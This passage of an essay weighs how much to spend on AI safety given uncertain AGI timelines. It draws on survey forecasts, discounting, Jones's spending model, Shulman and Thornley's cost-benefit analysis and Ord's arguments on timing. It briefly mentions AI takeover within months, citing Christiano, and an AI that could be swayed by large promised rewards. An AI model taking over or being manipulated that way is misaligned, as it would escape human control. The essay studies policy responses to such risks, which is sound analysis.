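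Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date is most convenient, a mistake he thinks is common among policymakers. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as though it won't because the experts say it might not. Tom would make the same mistake if he used his 2076 median as a reason to ignore the chance of AGI by 2036.

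The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks this probably won't happen until the events are already upon us, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. He doesn't argue for this at length, but some evidence supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems have sometimes gained specific abilities suddenly even while their overall performance improved steadily. For example, they got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, so this doesn't prove that there will be no clear warning, but it is a reason not to count on one.

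People who accept the same wide distribution for when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how to divide the work between early and late AGI. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Broad Timelines* agrees with Ord about the distribution but thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Ord agrees that the world should do more to prepare for AGI coming early, but he worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far in that direction.

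### Whether the forecasts are just guesses

Bouchard's more basic objection, in *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, is that surveys collect "opinions, guesses, or intuitions" without requiring respondents to cite evidence. If nobody knows when AGI will arrive, surveying a thousand people won't help much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists do explain their answers, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. The leader of the AI Impacts surveys also argues, in the organisation's *FAQ*, that critics underestimate how robust and credible the method is. But a well-run survey can accurately measure what researchers believe even if they lack good reasons for believing it.

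The best evidence for Bouchard's view comes from AI Impacts' own results. AI Impacts asks some people when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why. If a small change in wording can move the answer that much, the exact date isn't reliable.

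It is also unclear whether the choice of respondents makes the surveys' dates too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But AI Impacts' latest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws from, and this would probably make its dates too late.

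Forecasters have a short track record on AI, and some of their biggest misses came from expecting too little. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. In spring 2026, the institute asked its panel about the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. One model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. A few cases can't show that the same people are wrong about AGI, but they give Tom no reason to think that experts habitually overestimate AI progress.

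A skeptic could also fairly object that the table's 3% chance of AGI within ten years comes from the choice of curve and not from anything anyone knows about AI. Changing the lognormal curve's spread from 0.8 to 0.5 would lower that chance to about 0.1%, and changing it to 1.2 would raise it to about 10%. Nobody has observed the spread, so someone who picked 0.8 only because it looked reasonable has a weak argument for spending a lot because of the 3%.

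The skeptic's estimate also depends on a curve. With a lognormal curve and a median of 45 years, a ten-year chance of 0.01% requires a spread of about 0.4, which means being 90% sure that AGI is at least 27 years away. The results that make surveys look unreliable are also a reason to doubt that confidence. If researchers give answers as inconsistent as 2042 and 2098 for when the same thing will happen, those answers can hardly show that it won't happen by 2036.

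A better way to estimate the chance of AGI within the next decade is to look at what AI can do now, what AGI would still need and how quickly that gap is closing. Tom might do this and conclude that the chance is about 1%. That would be a much better reason for a small budget than his median forecast.

### How far the forecasts have moved

Ord reproduces a chart by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, showing that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Someone who made a 50-year spending plan at the start of that period would have expected to have 45 years left at the end, when the forecast was about 5.

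AI Impacts' surveys of researchers also shifted toward earlier dates, but later and more gradually. The median date for machines doing every task moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, then to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. AI Impacts found that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades between 2022 and 2023, depending on the question.

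The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. *AI 2027* described AI automating its own research in 2027. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034.

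The dates soon got earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of this shift came from new measurements, and part came from a judgement that may have been sensible. Because a new model had impressed him, Kokotajlo lowered the length of task he thought such an AI would need to handle from three years to one.

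In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were by August describing "huge weaknesses" in their original method. It wasn't clear what length of task would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would.

A single new measurement can still change the AI Futures model's forecast substantially. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems choose research experiments, compared with human experts. Putting its result into the model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The paper calls this substitution naive. The best system did 2.3 times as well as the experts on the paper's measure, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

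The November forecast of 2027 came a few weeks later, and not everyone accepted it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are overreacting to METR's estimate, and he thinks many of them are only now coming to believe things they should have believed months ago. He reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

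This makes it risky for Tom to commit to a fifty-year budget based on any one forecast, including the recent short ones. But he shouldn't assume that his timeline will keep getting shorter just because most timelines have since 2020. If he has a good reason to expect that, he should shorten it now. Otherwise, he should expect it to move in either direction, perhaps by decades, long before he has spent most of the money.

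## What it is worth paying to avert a distant catastrophe

The skeptic's second premise is that averting a harm decades away is worth less today than averting the same harm now. Most economists would accept this, but Tom needs to know how much less, because preventing a catastrophe could still be worth a great deal of money after a discount of three-quarters.

### Valuing lives that are decades away

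When a government decides whether a safety measure is worth the cost, it usually relies on the value of a statistical life, the sum it will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that is their value of a statistical life. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies estimate the figure mainly from the extra pay people earn in dangerous jobs. European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

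The government then discounts later benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3% a year, and the federal office that reviews regulations tells agencies to try 3% and 7%. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary of Jones's earlier work on AI risk, points out that people who care a lot about the far future may prefer a rate below 1%.

Tom expects AGI 40 years later than Mara does. Preventing a catastrophe on his timeline is therefore worth 45% as much as preventing one on hers at a 2% discount rate, 31% as much at 3%, and 7% as much at 7%. If Mara is right to spend $1 billion a year, and Tom's budget should shrink in proportion, he should spend about $450 million a year at 2%, $310 million at 3%, or $67 million at 7%, and only the last of these is close to modest.

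The choice of discount rate depends on why we discount. One reason is that people can invest money they don't spend now and have more later. That is a good reason for Tom to save, but not necessarily for him to spend less in total. The other common reason is that people prefer to have benefits sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers find this hard to justify, because they don't see how the date of a benefit could make it matter less. For example, a child who would die in 2076 doesn't seem less important than one who would die in 2036.

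Rising incomes also offset some of the discounting, because richer people will pay more to avoid dying. The Department of Transportation has raised its value of a statistical life from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, partly for inflation and partly for growth in real incomes. If that value grows 1% a year faster than prices, a 3% discount rate works much like a 2% rate, and preventing a death in 50 years is worth about 37% as much as preventing one now, instead of 23%.

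### Jones's model

Discounting shows how Tom's budget should compare with Mara's, but not whether hers is right. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to work out the budget itself. He imagines a society of selfish people who face a single risk of extinction at some known date, and asks how much of their income they should give up to reduce it. They put no value on future generations. In its simplest form, his answer is:

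share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones calculates the share of GDP worth spending by multiplying the effectiveness of spending, the risk of extinction and the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

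The full model assumes diminishing returns instead of fixed effectiveness. In the baseline case, the 1% risk is 10 years away, the discount rate is 1% a year, and no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk. Each year's worth of GDP spent would halve the removable risk that remains. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the danger is 5 years away, the best budget is 16.9% a year. If it is 20 years away, the best budget is 10.2% a year, since people have more years in which to spend.

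These percentages are too high because the model underestimates the cost of the spending. But they are the best-known figures on the question, and comparing them across horizons shows which assumptions matter.

Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The risk, for example, varied from 0% to 2%, and the horizon from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, either because the risk was very low or because spending would do little to reduce it.

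This leaves fewer than 2% of runs in which the best budget is above zero but below 1% of GDP. Both the skeptic's few million dollars and the advocates' $10 billion a year fall in that range, so the model offers almost no support for a modest budget and very little for a large one of the size anyone is seriously planning.

### Extending the model to 60 years

Jones doesn't go beyond 20 years. The equation behind his results can be solved for longer horizons, though the answers are then an extension of his model and not his own findings. With his baseline assumptions, it is:

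e^(*Ax*) = *A* × 0.005 × 0.99^*T* × *V* × (1 − *x*)²

Here *x* is the share of GDP to spend each year, and *T* is the number of years until the danger. *A* is 0.693 × *T*, which reflects how the effects of spending build up over the years. 0.005 is the half of the 1% risk that can be removed, and 0.99^*T* is the discount factor. *V* is the value, in years of consumption, of the life people would have left at the time of the danger.

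Jones's typical person is 40 years old and has 40 years left, so *V* starts at 180 and falls to zero over 40 years. The formula *V* = 180 × (40 − *T*)/40 reproduces his published figures at 5, 10 and 20 years. Keeping *V* at 180 instead means counting whoever is alive when the danger comes. The table gives the best yearly budget as a share of GDP for each choice, at his 1% discount rate and at 3%.

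| Years until the danger | Today's 40-year-old, 1% rate | Whoever is alive then, 1% rate | Today's 40-year-old, 3% rate | Whoever is alive then, 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8% | 18.9% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 14.5% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| 30 | 5.4% | 11.5% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| 40 | 0 | 9.4% | 0 | 6.8% |
| 50 | 0 | 8.0% | 0 | 5.3% |
| 60 | 0 | 6.9% | 0 | 4.2% |

If only today's 40-year-old counts, the best budget falls to zero once AGI is about 37 years away at a 1% discount rate, or about 35 years away at 3%. Tom, whose median estimate for AGI is 50 years away, would then spend nothing. This is mostly because the 40-year-old will probably be dead by the time AGI arrives and can't lose much from a catastrophe, rather than because of the discount rate.

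Even a government that cares only about its present citizens has reason to spend something on a catastrophe decades away, because many of those citizens are children. A ten-year-old today will be 60 in 2076 and could expect to live another twenty years. Basing the calculation on a single average person works well enough for a danger ten years away, but at longer horizons it leaves these children out.

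Most people also care about what happens after they die, at least to their children and grandchildren. When Jones adds a modest concern for one future generation the size of the present one, his baseline budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. So anyone who uses this model to defend a small budget at 50 years has to assume that people under about 50 in 2076 don't matter, which few skeptics would want to say.

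### Paying for the near tail

Tom doesn't think AGI will arrive in exactly 50 years, so he should also ask what it is worth paying to reduce the risk in the next ten. The constant-chance timeline with a 45-year median gives a 14% chance of AGI within ten years. Multiplying that by his 5% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives gives a 0.7% risk over the decade. With that risk and a ten-year horizon, Jones's equation gives a budget of about 12% of GDP a year.

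On the lognormal timeline with the same median, the chance of AGI within ten years is only 3%, so the risk is 0.15%. The best budget is then zero, because in the model, spending is worthwhile only when the risk over the decade is above about 0.24%. Given Tom's conditional risk, he should spend heavily if he thinks AGI has more than about a 4.7% chance of arriving by 2036, and nothing if he thinks the chance is lower.

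A small change in Tom's beliefs can therefore change his best budget enormously. If he gave Mara's timeline a one in five chance of being right, his ten-year chance could rise from 2% to 12%, and his best budget from zero to about 10% of GDP. It seems unlikely that he should respond by going from spending nothing to spending almost $3 trillion a year. Under a better model, he would spend something in both cases.

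### The cost of ten years of spending

The larger budgets also cost selfish people more than they are worth to them. In Jones's baseline case, each person gives up 15.8% of a $56,000 income every year for ten years, or about $88,000, to lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The problem seems to be that the March 2025 version of the paper counts all ten years of spending when it calculates the reduction in risk, but only one year when it calculates what people give up. Jones avoids this in his introduction, where he takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over 10 or 20 years. But the full model doesn't do this, and in January 2026 Gilson still reported the 8% average from the simulations, alongside Jones's main recommendation of at least 1% of GDP.

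Correcting this means dividing the right-hand side of the equation by *T*. The best budget in the baseline case is then zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. It is also zero for every other entry in the table. In the ten-year calculation, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. To reach that threshold, Tom would need to give AGI a 47% chance of arriving by 2036, which would put his timeline close to Mara's.

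The correction matters more for distant dangers, since the model leaves out nine years of costs when AGI is ten years away and forty-nine when it is fifty years away. Spending can still be worthwhile after the correction. Mara and Tom believe the risk is higher than Jones's 1%. Suppose it is 5%, AGI is certain to arrive on each of their median dates, and everyone alive on that date counts. With the corrected cost and Jones's 1% discount rate, Mara should spend about 11.5% of GDP a year for ten years, and Tom about 1.7% a year for fifty years.

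Tom's yearly budget is less than a sixth of Mara's, but his total is about three-quarters of hers (0.87 years of GDP compared with 1.15). This comparison supports a smaller yearly budget much more strongly than a smaller total.

Raising the discount rate to 3% lowers Tom's budget to zero, even with the 5% risk. This happens because the model discounts the lives he might save in 2076 but not the money he would spend in the years just before. A dollar spent in 2070 would still be worthwhile, so a high discount rate gives Tom a reason to spend late but only a weak reason to plan to spend little.

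### Why a best budget of zero doesn't rule out small grants

These zeros support a skeptic's case less than they might seem to, because they come from the shape of the curve that Jones assumes, which is especially unrealistic for small sums.

On his curve, the first dollar is only slightly more effective than the hundred-billionth. Spending 1% of a year's GDP, or $290 billion, removes about 0.7% of the removable risk. The skeptic's $3 million removes about a hundred-thousandth as much risk, so if the $290 billion isn't worth spending, the $3 million isn't either.

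In practice, someone with $3 million can choose the best few projects available, whereas someone with $290 billion would have to fund almost everything. Hanson's small group watching for signs of trouble would be among the first projects funded, and it could easily be hundreds of times more useful per dollar than the average project in a $290 billion programme.

The first few million dollars are also very easy to justify. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Before discounting, $3 million is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in a billion. If Tom thinks the risk over the next ten years is 0.1%, the money has to remove about a millionth of that risk. Bouchard might still say that nobody knows how to do even that, but her objection would then be to the available projects rather than to how far away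 the danger is.

The best budget depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating spending to risk. Jones's simple formula assumes that a 1% rise in spending always reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size, however small the budget. The first dollars are therefore extremely valuable, and the best budget is never zero. For the 0.15% risk on the lognormal timeline, the formula gives 0.27% of GDP, whereas the full model gives zero. Spread over ten years, the formula's figure is 0.027% of GDP a year, or about $8 billion, which is close to what the advocates hope to deploy.

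### How much safety the money buys

Both answers depend on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones guesses that a 1% rise in spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. At that minimum, doubling the whole world's spending would cut the risk by less than 1%. He has no data on AI safety spending to support this guess, though it sounds cautious. His simulations assume that spending a full year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely.

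A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post about underfunding sharpens this complaint. People who work on reducing AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, so the commenter would be very concerned if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on the problem. On Jones's curve, more money always helps at least a little, so the curve can't represent spending that increases the risk. This objection is strong against spending hundreds of billions quickly but much weaker against a budget of a few billion, which funders could increase gradually while they check what works.

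It also isn't clear what the spending would consist of. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises this in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* During the pandemic, the cost of safety was fairly well defined, since people stayed at home and produced less. But most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it. If a rule delays a useful medical AI by two years, patients lose two years of its benefits, and that loss never appears in a safety budget. Jones treats the pace of AI development as fixed, so he leaves out both this loss and the safety that might come from a slower pace.

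Lashkari also points out that Jones assumes people know the odds. Someone who dislikes relying on unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible risk, which would usually mean spending more. On the other hand, people will learn about AI as it develops, but in Jones's model they choose a budget once and never revise it. This matters much more for Tom than for Mara because he has five times as long to learn.

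The model also assumes that if AGI arrives in 2076, a dollar spent in 2027 achieves as much as a dollar spent in 2075. Tom should spend less now than these figures suggest if early money achieves less because nobody yet knows what to study, and more if early work takes decades to produce results.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost and benefit of a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and ask whether the US government should buy it. This way they don't have to guess a whole curve. They count only American lives and, like Jones, don't need to put any value on distant generations.

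They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, the package would cut each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points and save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion.

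They then assume the least favourable timing, in which the government pays everything up front and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit is still $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to people who are already alive. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

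The weakest part of this is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which the authors defend only by calling it a low bar. They ask readers to imagine a thousand possible versions of our world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible for the whole package, which includes prototype vaccines and early detection of new viruses, but it doesn't show whether the AI part would pass by itself.

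The AI part is also surprisingly small. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or about $1 billion a year. This is the same as Mara's budget and less than funders expect to grant in 2026. Shulman and Thornley make a good case for spending heavily on catastrophes in general, but they propose spending much less on AI than Jones does.

To apply their method to Tom, suppose the government spends the $10 billion now and any benefit comes in 50 years. At $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $290 billion. The $10 billion pays for itself if it removes about 1/1,450 of Tom's 5% risk. At a 7% rate, it has to remove about 1/215 of it.

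Researchers will struggle to meet these targets if they have no idea what will help, but can meet them easily if today's work is even slightly relevant to AGI. On this calculation, a long timeline means a billion-dollar budget has to achieve more to be worthwhile, but not an unreasonable amount. Tom's decision depends mostly on whether he thinks the work can remove half a percent of the risk, which is a question about premise 3.

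### What governments actually pay

Governments may value the prevention of extinction much less than these calculations assume. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this using American spending on defence against asteroids. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier puts the cost of the defence programme at a generous $3 billion over about a decade and guesses that it halved the risk. On these figures, the programme saves roughly 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years, so the United States paid only about $750,000 per expected life saved.

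Jones uses $7.5 million per life for a ten-year horizon, ten times Chevalier's figure. If he used Chevalier's figure instead, his baseline budget would be zero even without any correction for the cost.

This evidence is hard to interpret. A country might spend little on asteroids because its citizens care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. But Chevalier reports that only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence at all, so indifference isn't an obvious explanation. People may also struggle to think clearly about very small probabilities. And a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free, so each country has a reason to leave the job to others.

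This last problem is at least as bad for AI. Other countries can use safety research the United States pays for without contributing, and they might speed up if it slows its own companies down. Shulman and Thornley also see an opportunity here, since several countries could share the cost of a measure that is too expensive for any one of them. Chevalier's evidence is mostly about what governments are likely to spend. It would lower Tom's estimate of what they should spend only if he thinks they spent the right amount on asteroids.

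### Other dangers before and after AGI

Tom also has to consider that something else might destroy civilisation first. If a nuclear war or an engineered virus kills everyone in 2060, any money he spent preventing an AI catastrophe in 2076 will have been wasted.

Thorstad generalizes this point. Suppose every future century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Humanity's expected future is then worth four times as much as a single century if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand times as much if it is 0.1%. The more dangerous the world is in general, the less humanity gains from surviving any one danger. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about 50 years of human existence when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only about six months when it is 20%.

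This is a problem for people who argue both that the world is extremely dangerous and that preventing extinction has astronomical value, because the first claim undermines the second unless the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% for good. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do a lot to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts all year they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time they have.

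He doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Growing wiser, becoming richer and settling other planets might each help, but he doesn't think any of them would reduce the risk nearly enough. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by helping a single authority to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most for AI safety, because if AGI that goes well would make humanity much safer afterwards, preventing an AI catastrophe also secures a much longer future.

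Thorstad's argument is a good reply to Bostrom's enormous numbers, which depend on humanity surviving for a very long time. It is much weaker against Jones or Shulman and Thornley, who count mainly the people alive now or soon after, and Thorstad accepts that benefits to them might justify some of the work. The chance of an earlier catastrophe hardly changes Tom's calculation either. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century and a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. Even if every such war ended civilisation, the chance of either happening in the next 50 years would be only about 4%. That would reduce the value of preventing an AI catastrophe in 2076 by about 4%, while a 3% discount rate reduces it by 77%.

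## Whether to wait until more is known

Tom could agree that preventing a catastrophe in 2076 is worth billions of dollars and still spend almost nothing this year, because he expects the money to do more good later. He bases this on premises 3 and 4: researchers can't achieve much while nobody knows how engineers will build AGI, and people in the 2050s will know more, have more money and still be able to act in time.

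### The case for waiting

In *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, Bouchard imagines people in the 1890s who somehow come to fear that countries will one day build city-destroying bombs and set them off by accident. They don't know whether such a bomb would use gravity, ice or energy from another dimension, so they can't work out what might set it off. By the 1940s, people who understood nuclear physics could do a lot to prevent accidents. Bouchard thinks they were probably millions of times better placed to help, and that if AGI is decades away, money for AGI safety may also be millions of times more effective later.

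Taken literally, this argument also counts against her own budget. If money will achieve a million times as much later, $3 million spent today does as much good as $3 spent then, and she should save nearly all of it. Her proposal makes more sense if she exempts the research she wants to fund from the argument, because people can use that research to decide when to start the rest of the work.

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson uses the more extreme comparison of asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He says it would have been crazy for them to build a field of experts, because a field is useful only if it is ready at about the time people need it. He expects most AI problems to be more like car crashes, which are each small enough that engineers could wait for real ones and learn from them. He allows for exceptions, such as weapons that two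 countries would do better to ban by treaty than to build, but doubts there are many.

The history of the bomb is less favourable to waiting than either comparison suggests. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, points out that H.G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, 31 years before Hiroshima. Wells wrote that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. He couldn't have designed a safety catch for such a bomb, but he could see that the hard question would be how countries could live with these weapons. His answer, that they would inevitably form a world government, was wrong. Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the knowledge Bouchard would have waited for, only at the end of 1938, less than seven years before the United States used the bomb.

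The other reason to wait is that invested money grows. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, a dollar becomes $2.43 in 30 years. Spending the dollar today is therefore better only if work done now is worth more than 2.43 times as much as the same work done in 30 years. The table gives this multiple for other periods and rates of return.

| Real growth per year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 60 years |
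|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 18.7 |

The hurdle is lower if research gets more expensive. Suppose investments grow 5% a year, but researchers' pay rises 2% a year faster than prices. Tom's money then buys only about 3% more research each year, so the 3% row applies to him.

He also might never get to spend the money usefully. If there is a 1% chance each year that the fund collapses or that whoever runs it loses interest, the 30-year hurdle at 3% falls from 2.4 to 1.8. On Tom's lognormal timeline, there is about a 26% chance that AGI arrives within those 30 years, and money he has locked away until then would be too late. Allowing for this as well lowers the hurdle to about 1.3. (A fund that could spend early if AGI looked close would lose less.)

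Investment returns are a fairly weak reason to wait 30 years and a stronger one to wait 60. The case for waiting depends mostly on how much more researchers will know later.

### Ord's five considerations

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason to do the work later and four to do it sooner.

His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the less we know about what will help. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might later learn that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that regulation mattered more than technical research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Her bet would have been reasonable given what she knew, but she could have made a better one by waiting.

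One reason to start sooner is course setting. A movement might be training specialists to deal with one particular risk when it should be training people who can move between problems, and it will waste less training if somebody notices the mistake early.

Self-improvement is also better done early. Someone who is going to get a university degree should usually get it at the start of their career, when they have the most years left to use it. Similarly, an organisation that could become more efficient or less likely to collapse should usually make those changes early.

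Growing the movement can be worth even more. Ord thinks an early hour spent persuading others to join could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later. That would exceed every hurdle in the table, including the 18.7 for 60 years at 5%. But he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart, and its growth levels off once it has reached the people who are easiest to interest.

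Ord's last reason is serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until others finish. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety research is like this, a large budget in 2070 can't make up for a late start. Ord is least certain about this reason. The examples he knows from business suggest starting only a couple of years ahead, which would hardly matter to Tom.

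Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If specific research now is worth a tenth as much, it falls short of the 30-year hurdle of 2.4 by a factor of 24. If "ten times" is also relative to later work, growth and course setting clear every hurdle except those for 50 and 60 years at 5%.

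When Ord wrote this, the median date for human-level AI in the surveys he cited was 2040 or 2050, 25 to 35 years ahead. So he was advising people with roughly the same timeline as Tom's side of the debate has today. He told them to put more of the next decade's effort into growth and direction, and to leave more of the specific research for later.

The distinction is hard to keep in practice. Ord says that a field may need some early research to find out whether the risk is real, to win academic respect and to attract donors. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay argues that a field attracts researchers by doing interesting research, because talking about research attracts people who like to talk about it. The commenter also thinks that researchers learn things from trying to solve a problem that they wouldn't learn from years of planning. If so, Tom can't build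 a useful field for the 2050s without paying for some research that may turn out to be wrong.

### How long the work takes

Waiting is safe only if the warning is longer than the lead time, the years between starting a piece of work and being able to use it. If the necessary research takes 20 years and Tom starts today, his lognormal timeline gives a 13% chance that AGI arrives before the work is finished. If he starts in ten years, that rises to 26%. For research that takes five years, the chance is about 0.2% if he starts today and 7% if he starts in ten years.

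Nobody knows which lead time is closer to the truth. Ord's business examples suggest a short one. Alexander gives reasons to expect a long one in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, a 2015 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thinks an AI that reasons by multiplying probabilities by payoffs might do anything for someone who promises it a large enough reward, however implausible the promise. This is a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven or hell is reason enough to believe in God. Philosophers had argued about the wager for 345 years without finding a general solution. He also mentions that researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI allowed two months for teaching computers to understand human language.

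Pascal's Wager is a poor guide to how early AI safety work needs to start, because engineers may not need to solve the wager. People generally don't hand over their savings to strangers who promise them infinite rewards, even though they can't say exactly what is wrong with the offer. The Dartmouth example is a better guide because it shows that experts can underestimate by several decades how long a problem will take, although the researchers' mistake was about building AI rather than making it safe.

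Hanson answers that most of the work can't begin until people have a real system, and that they will usually have time to fix it then. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* (2019). Byrnes agrees completely that there will be more safety work to do once people know what they are building, but he thinks there is already plenty to do, such as working out what it would mean for an AI to pursue a limited task, or whether people should build AI with explicit goals at all.

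His best argument is that gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough time, because people can see a fault in a machine without knowing how to fix it. He describes a scenario in which AI systems get more powerful over a decade or two, with worse accidents every year. People propose fixes after each accident, but these either fail or make the systems less useful, so developers carry on with the more powerful designs. Some countries regulate, while others decide that an even smarter AI will solve the problem. If AGI takes *N* years and making it safe takes *N* + 5, the safety work will be finished five years too late, however smoothly AI improves.

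This shows that Hanson's gradualism isn't enough to justify waiting, but not that early work would help. If researchers need real systems before they can make any progress, starting in 2027 instead of 2057 saves no time. Byrnes says the problems he lists won't get much easier as AI advances, but he gives little evidence for this, and Bouchard and Hanson deny it.

Byrnes also thinks that some of the important decisions are being made now. Today's research affects what kind of AGI people eventually build, and some kinds may be much harder to control. If researchers could show decades in advance that one approach was dangerous, the world might be able to agree to pursue another. It would be much harder to stop everyone from running the finished program once somebody had posted it online. This is Ord's course setting applied to all of AI research. Predicting a design's dangers that far ahead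 would be very valuable if anyone could do it, so premise 3 matters here too.

### Whether people will know when to stop waiting

Bouchard and Hanson both want to spend more once there is evidence that it is time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no such evidence will settle the matter. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but people leave the building when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for leaving.

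Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but only three of eight groups of three students did. When the student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student responded 10% of the time. He thinks the signs of AGI will be like the smoke, in that somebody will always be able to explain them away and people will look around to see whether anyone else is worried.

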